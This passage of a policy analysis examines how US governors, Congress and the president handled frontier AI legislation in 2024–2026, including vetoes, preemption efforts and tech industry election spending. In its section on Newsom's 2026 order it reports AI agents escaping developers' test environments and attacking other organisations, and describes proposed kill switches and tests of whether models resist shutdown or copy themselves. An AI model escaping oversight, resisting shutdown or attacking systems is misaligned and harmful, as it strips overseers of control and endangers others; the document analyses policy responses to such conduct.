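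Hochul has therefore bargained over one AI bill, vetoed another and acted on her own in a third case, all within a year. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes a similar mix the previous December, when she signed several technology bills but rejected one on health data privacy. It attributes this to her long practice of balancing the interests of labour unions and industry.

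### Governors and bills on risky uses

In March 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, which covered high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan, rather than frontier models. The bill had passed narrowly in a legislature where Democrats held slim majorities in both chambers. Youngkin was a Republican, so party disagreement could explain his veto, though not Newsom's.

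HB 2094 is still a useful comparison because it regulated AI by its use, as Newsom had said good rules should, and another governor vetoed it anyway.

Colorado had enacted a similar law in 2024. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it but told legislators he had reservations about its effect on innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). He could have vetoed the bill over those reservations but left legislators to repair it, and in May 2026 he signed a narrower replacement.

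Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI bill, SB 5, in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, formally asked him to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts this among the industry's recent defeats. Polis's and Lamont's decisions weaken the idea that governors generally stop AI bills when companies object. But to compare their resistance with Newsom's, we would need to know how hard companies lobbied each of them.

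### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The law covers much the same large developers as California's SB 53 and requires them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, three times California's maximum.

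The law also requires these companies to hire independent auditors every year. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) called this the first such requirement in the country.

TechNet, the trade group that also fought California's bills, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A legislative committee in California took much the same argument seriously and concluded that the state should build up the auditing profession first. Illinois, also a Democratic state, came to a different conclusion. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, thought specialised firms and the large accounting companies could already do the work.

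Auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass more easily. Audits can still catch a company that doesn't do what it has published, which a state official would otherwise find hard to discover.

SB 315 is a restraint by the standard used for SB 53, and it is stronger than SB 53. It is hard to reconcile with a claim that governments everywhere refuse to restrain AI developers. But it does not show that Pritzker would have withstood the campaign Newsom faced. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Legislators had changed the text to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. They clarified what auditors should examine, protected companies' confidential information and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. They also delayed the start from 2027 to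 2028, CBS News reported.

Because the two leading developers supported the bill, legislators risked little by voting for it. The 110–0 vote may therefore be weaker evidence of members' commitment than California's 48–16 vote for a bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed.

Legislators in Illinois estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 40 per cent of the American AI market but only about 20 per cent of the population. A company that must satisfy auditors in Illinois will probably not run a laxer safety programme for customers in Ohio, so one large state can set a standard for much of the country.

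This changes what opponents gain by persuading a single governor. Suppose, for illustration, that ten large states each have a 20 per cent chance of enacting a strict law, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

A veto in one state removes only one of the ten chances. Companies that want to avoid strict rules altogether would do better to have Congress displace state laws (preemption), because a single decision would cover every state.

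### The Senate's vote and the president's order

In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to use a budget bill in Congress to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote was a heavy defeat for the industry but weak evidence that senators wanted to restrain AI developers. They voted only to let states make rules. A senator who opposed most AI regulation might still have thought that states should decide, or that a budget bill was the wrong place for a moratorium. And once the moratorium was sure to lose, its remaining supporters had little to gain by voting for it.

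Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. He directs federal agencies to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress enacts one.

As in California, one executive acted against the apparent wishes of a very large majority. But Newsom's veto ended SB 1047, while Trump's order left every state law in force. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but an announcement of the president's policy does not. The president can tell federal agencies what to do, but they can use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given them.

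| What the order directs | What agencies can do without Congress | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by a Justice Department task force | Ask courts to strike down state laws | Judges must find a legal ground |
| A Commerce Department list of onerous laws | Publish the list | The list does not cancel any law |
| Conditions on federal broadband money | Deny some of the money to states on the list | Existing federal law limits the conditions |
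| Conditions on other grants | Ask states to promise not to enforce their laws | Agencies need discretion over the grant |
| A federal disclosure standard for AI models | The Federal Communications Commission can consider one | The commission needs authority from an existing statute |
| A statement on deceptive AI | The Federal Trade Commission can explain how it reads its own statute | Courts can reject that reading |
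| A proposed federal law | The White House can draft it | Congress must pass it |

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in December 2025 that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. His organisation opposes the administration's policy, but the order supports him on this point. It asks Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress, which would have been unnecessary if he could override state laws by order. Even that bill was not to override state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

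An order without legal force over the states can still deter legislators from passing a strict law, because their state may have to pay for a lawsuit and could lose federal money. The order evidently didn't deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Lamont and Pritzker signed their bills the following year.

### What became of the order

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department was due to publish its list by 11 March but had not done so by late April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) and the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

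On 24 April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 law. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in how AI treats people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity (Justice Department, 2026). A victory on that ground would not have endangered SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not concern discrimination. Jenner & Block noted that the department did not raise the law's effect on interstate commerce, one of the main objections in Trump's order.

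Colorado's legislature replaced the law before any court ruled. The privacy centre complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuit may have led legislators to act sooner, but Polis had wanted changes since 2024, so federal pressure was probably not the only reason for the replacement.

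In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Butler's organisation replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

No court had settled the matter by the end of November. A federal judge did let Minnesota enforce its ban on using AI to make sexual images of real people while xAI challenged it, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. That case was about free speech, not preemption. The judge gave weight to the law's near-unanimous support in the legislature, so large majorities can help a law survive in court even if they are weak evidence of what its supporters privately wanted.

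Congress did not provide the missing statute either. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed displacing state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

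In November Trahan published an outline that changed the bill to let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that she may go ahead without him. By then Democrats had won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December.

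Trump has done less to stop state regulation than Newsom did with one veto. He needed judges or Congress to overturn a state's frontier AI law, and by early December 2026 neither had done so.

### How far the cases can be compared

| Measure | Subject | Legislators' vote | What the executive did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Frontier models | 48–16 and 30–9 | Newsom vetoed it | A milder law a year later |
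| HB 2094, Virginia, 2025 | High-risk uses | Passed narrowly | Youngkin vetoed it | No law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Frontier models | Passed both chambers | Hochul signed it after a bargain | A law without the release ban |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Frontier models | 110–0 and 52–5 | Pritzker signed it | A law with annual audits |
| Accuracy warnings, New York, 2026 | Notices to users | Nearly unanimous | Hochul vetoed it | No law |
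| Data-centre pause, New York, 2026 | Construction | Passed both chambers | Hochul ordered a narrower pause | Bill undecided on 23 November |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, US, 2025 | Preemption | Senate voted 99–1 to remove it | Trump issued an order against onerous state laws | State laws still in force |

Only three of these measures were frontier AI bills. Including SB 53, governors signed three of four. Even if the decisions had been independent, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run signing rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. They were not independent, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California.

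The bills also differed from governor to governor, which makes it hard to separate the governor's influence from the bill's. Pritzker never received a release ban, so we can't tell whether he would have accepted one. Hochul and Newsom each received one, and neither let it become law. Most governors may be inclined to reject such a ban, or these two may just have listened to the same companies. A fair test would require sending the same text to several governors at about the same time, with similar lobbying.

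The table also leaves out bills that never reached an executive. The computer industry association's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. Governors vetoed some of the rest, but many probably failed in the legislature, where opponents can stop a bill without persuading a governor.

Utah's HB 286 is one of the missing bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, wrote it to cover developers above California's computing threshold. It would have required the largest of them to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent.

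On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Trump cannot veto Utah's laws, and the bill never reached the governor, so a list of vetoes would omit this case. Other senators may have had their own doubts about the bill, but opposition from a president of their own party gave them a strong reason to let it die.

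After the letter, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. In December, Keith reported that Fiefia planned to bring the bill back in the coming session.

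## What happened when the same governor came to favour stronger rules?

On 18 September 2026, almost two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how California could impose several of the duties in that bill. In late November he asked legislators to pass a new safety law within 30 days. By 4 December they had not passed one, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, was due to take office on 4 January.

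### The incidents and the September order

Newsom acted after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped their developers' control. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left the companies' test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations. California later sued OpenAI over an attack by hundreds of its agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Earlier in September, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

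Newsom argued in 2024 that rules should depend on whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, such as a hospital or a power grid. But the agents behind these attacks escaped during testing, so such rules would probably have done little to stop them. SB 1047's duties began before training, and its shutdown requirement covered any copy under the developer's control. The bill still might not have prevented the attacks, since a company can have a working off switch and notice the problem too late.

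Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. He asked them how to require a "kill switch" for emergencies, outside safety evaluators at AI companies, and independent checks on the safety frameworks that companies already had to publish. He also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings.

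The kill switch and the independent checks brought back versions of SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements. The order imposed no new duties on developers, but it told agencies to speed up their work on the two auditing laws Newsom had signed that month. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one.

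### What the November report proposed

Newsom released the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford University; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The governor's announcement, as printed in Random Lengths News, described the proposals as standards for all AI companies, but according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the proposals would apply to major developers of advanced models. If so, small developers would still escape the main duties, although Newsom had complained in 2024 that SB 1047 ignored dangerous small models.

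Under the report's proposal, state officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain a failure itself.

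Companies would need tested shutdown plans, drawn up with their cloud providers, for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Outside evaluators would check whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that the agencies acknowledged how hard it would be to disable models already running on independent servers. SB 1047's shutdown requirement had much the same gap.

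Independent evaluators would assess each large developer continuously and give the state their full findings. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see an unredacted audit report on request, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, but the developer would have hired the auditor. In 2026 the agencies proposed that the state license evaluators and revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or expertise. They also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, CalMatters reported.

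The proposal with no counterpart in SB 1047 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Developers would report every quarter what share of their computing power they used for automated AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk had become unacceptable.

The agencies wanted this power only in reserve. AI Special Session, which campaigns for an immediate cap, quotes their report on its *Newsom* page: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign argues that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late. Waiting has some logic, because officials would need to measure the research before they could limit it. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports strong AI rules, points out that companies might relabel their work to get around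 a badly drafted definition.

| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | Report of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control | The same ability, independently tested, and state power to order a shutdown |
| Outside checks | Annual audit by a firm the developer hires | Continuous assessment by evaluators the state licenses |
| Safety standards | Reasonable care under a protocol the developer writes | Minimum standards set by the state |
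| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Automated AI research | No specific duty | Quarterly reports on computing power and a reserve power to cap it |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Adds contractors and former employees to current law |

The report clearly goes further than SB 1047 on every subject in the table except whistleblowers. The 48-hour deadline is much shorter than the 15 days in the current law, SB 53. The 24-hour deadline is less of a change, since SB 53 already has a similar one. The new proposals would also require companies to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

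It is less clear that the plan as a whole is stricter. Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' list of recommendations includes an equivalent of SB 1047's release ban or its fines based on training costs. The minimum standards might have a similar effect, depending on what they require. According to Wiblin, a developer would have to prove that it was complying, and if it failed to, a court could stop it from developing models further until it did.

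### Thirty days to pass a law

On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He was confident that the next administration would act, but thought it would take five or six months longer. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reported that he was ready to hold a special session if legislative leaders were willing.

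He needed those leaders because a governor can call legislators back to Sacramento but can't make them pass anything. He also had little time. The old legislature's session ended on 30 November, and every bill still pending died with it. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December, mainly to organise itself, then go home until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reports that Chris Micheli, the lobbyist who compiled the veto figures, thought a December session unlikely. Newsom had contributed to the lack of time himself. He mentioned a special session in September but gave the agencies until 16 November, two weeks before the old session ended.

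By 1 December Newsom was planning another executive order instead. It would let agencies begin preparing for laws he thought could pass within a few months, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but did not name them. State senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney had made proposals, Becker on "pacing" AI development and McNerney on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Asked whether the order was meant to influence the next administration, Newsom said there was "no time to waste".

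CalMatters thought Becerra, also a Democrat, was more likely than Newsom to call any special session, but Becerra's spokesperson did not immediately answer its question about one. Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wiblin noticed that this list leaves out the cap on automated AI research. Becerra may have been summarising, but the cap could restrict the companies' own research more directly than anything he named.

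The way legislators pass a bill would affect both how soon it takes effect and how many votes it needs:

| Route | Votes needed (Assembly, Senate) | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | 41, 21 | January 2028 |
| Special session | 41, 21 | About three months after the session ends |
| Urgency bill | 54, 27 | The day the governor signs it |

The dates come from Wiblin. CalMatters reported that a law from a special session would take effect immediately, but Wiblin says only an urgency bill does. An urgency bill needs the same two-thirds majority as a veto override, so legislators who object to strong rules have much more power over it. It fails if 27 Assembly members or 14 senators decline to vote for it, whereas stopping an ordinary bill takes 40 Assembly members or 20 senators. SB 1047's 48 Assembly votes would have fallen short of two-thirds. SB 53 had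 enough votes in both chambers, but it was much milder.

### The money spent on the new legislature

Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races in 2026, according to CalMatters' count in JPR's *After Silicon Valley spending spree*. Grow California, a committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, which got most of its money from Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Together, the two groups accounted for 30 per cent of all independent spending (spending by groups outside the candidates' campaigns) on legislative races.

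Much of the money went to moderate Democrats running against more progressive ones backed by unions, and at least nine business-backed Democrats won seats. In one Assembly district covering parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, outside groups spent $9.2 million before the June primary to attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader, and promote Mark Pulido. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño, whose own polls had shown her well ahead of Pulido, blamed the spending for her defeat. In a Los Angeles Senate district, Grow California spent $4.6 million on Sara Hernandez, who beat Sarah Rascón. Robert Rivas, the Assembly speaker, also endorsed Hernandez, so she might have won without the money.

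The spending failed in a district north of San Francisco. Jackie Elward, a progressive who had called for moratoriums on "anything related to AI", won even though a committee funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting her Democratic opponent, Eric Lucan. David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, thought the early spending had made Elward better known and turned voters against Lucan, although he disavowed it. Some Republicans backed by California Leads also lost, including a sitting senator, Tony Strickland. Political analysts told KQED, in *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, that most of the successes came in safe Democratic districts. The money there could affect only which Democrat won.

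It is hard to say how much opposition to AI rules the money bought. Grow California and California Leads say they don't advocate for any particular issue, and Larsen wants the state to stop all new data centres until AI is more heavily regulated. Meta California, a third committee, openly seeks legislators who are receptive to "AI innovation". It spent $2.6 million on five Democrats, about 5 per cent of the $50 million total, and at least three of them won. But companies have good reason to present their spending as support for moderation in general, since voters distrust them. McCuan sees the spending as an attempt to get ahead of a public that is increasingly sceptical of AI.

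None of the newcomers had voted on an AI bill by early December. Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, expects the money to influence their votes but points out that they also need to satisfy their districts. The newcomers would matter most on an urgency bill, because it takes fewer members to block one.

### Wiener's election to Congress

San Francisco voters elected Wiener to succeed Pelosi in the US House. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed his opponent, fellow Democrat Connie Chan. Some of the wealthy technology leaders whose support Wiener had sought while pushing AI regulation backed his campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*.

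He also had help from the AI industry. Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic, reportedly put another $3 million into supporting him in October. Zhou (2026) suggested in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that this might be more than Chan's whole campaign had received.

A politician could conclude from Wiener's victory that writing AI safety laws need not end a career, even when powerful people in the party object. The evidence is limited, because voters knew him at least as well for his work on housing and LGBTQ+ rights. The race also shows that AI money was on both sides of the 2026 elections. Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53, so it was helping a legislator who had shown he would take its views into account.

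Wiener, now a representative-elect, wants "very strong action" on AI in the new Congress (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). The state Senate has lost the person who steered both bills through it, just as it is about to consider much stronger ones.

### Has the obstacle moved to the legislature?

Newsom's change of position tests two readings of the 2024 veto. We would expect the law to change soon if the veto-player reading is right, and other people to resist stronger rules in his place if the unwillingness reading is right.

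By 4 December, 11 weeks after Newsom's order, there was no new law. That is weak evidence of resistance, because legislators had almost no opportunity to pass one. They had gone home before he issued the order, and the agencies' recommendations came out 12 days before the legislative session ended.

There are some signs that the new legislature will be willing to pass stronger rules. According to Wiblin, Rivas has said AI safety rules will be a top priority, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each chamber. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that in October lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for "comprehensive" safeguards. But the majority may still divide over a particular bill, and SB 1047 lost the support of some Democrats once the campaign against it grew.

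On the earlier scale of strictness, which uses invented positions, legislators could become the obstacle without changing their views. SB 53 has moved the status quo to 4. The median legislator, at 7, would accept any bill up to 10, so an ordinary bill could be very strict if the governor agreed. An urgency bill needs a two-thirds majority, and the member whose vote decides that majority, at 4.2, would accept nothing above 4.4. This member hardly mattered when the governor was at 4, because the governor would have vetoed a strict bill anyway. With a governor at 9, an urgency bill could be only slightly stricter than current law. The attacks by AI agents may also have moved legislators towards stricter rules, which would leave more room for a strict urgency bill.

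It is also hard to know how much weight to give Newsom's change of position. Politicians widely expect him to run for president, and in an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. A departing governor can demand a bill and leave the legislature to drop it, much as a legislator can vote for a bill while expecting a veto. Newsom will get credit for the proposals, while Becerra will have to enforce them and answer to companies that dislike them. Newsom's request for a vote before January is some evidence that he meant it, since he would have had to sign the result, but it is weaker evidence if he expected the leaders to refuse.

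On the other hand, Newsom had new evidence. In his veto message, he had asked for analysis of how AI was developing, and the escaped agents were evidence that anybody could understand. If he sincerely thought in 2024 that the danger was unproven, that evidence alone could have changed his mind. This partly supports the bill-specific reading. But it doesn't reconcile the new proposals with his main objection to SB 1047's design, because the proposals would still regulate large developers and how they train their models, whether or not anyone uses those models in a high-risk setting.

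The incidents also changed other people's views, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of Newsom's. By the autumn the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for outside evaluators inside frontier companies, so Newsom could support some of these rules with less fear of the companies than in 2024. Public support for such rules was less new. Wiblin says about three-quarters of Californians already wanted mandatory safety testing before the recent incidents, and most had liked the idea of SB 1047.

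Even if the legislature passed a law, companies could challenge it in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that it restricts free speech, reaches beyond California's borders or lets the state shut down a model without due process. The governor could also veto the bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047 in 2024, and Becerra will hold that power from 4 January.
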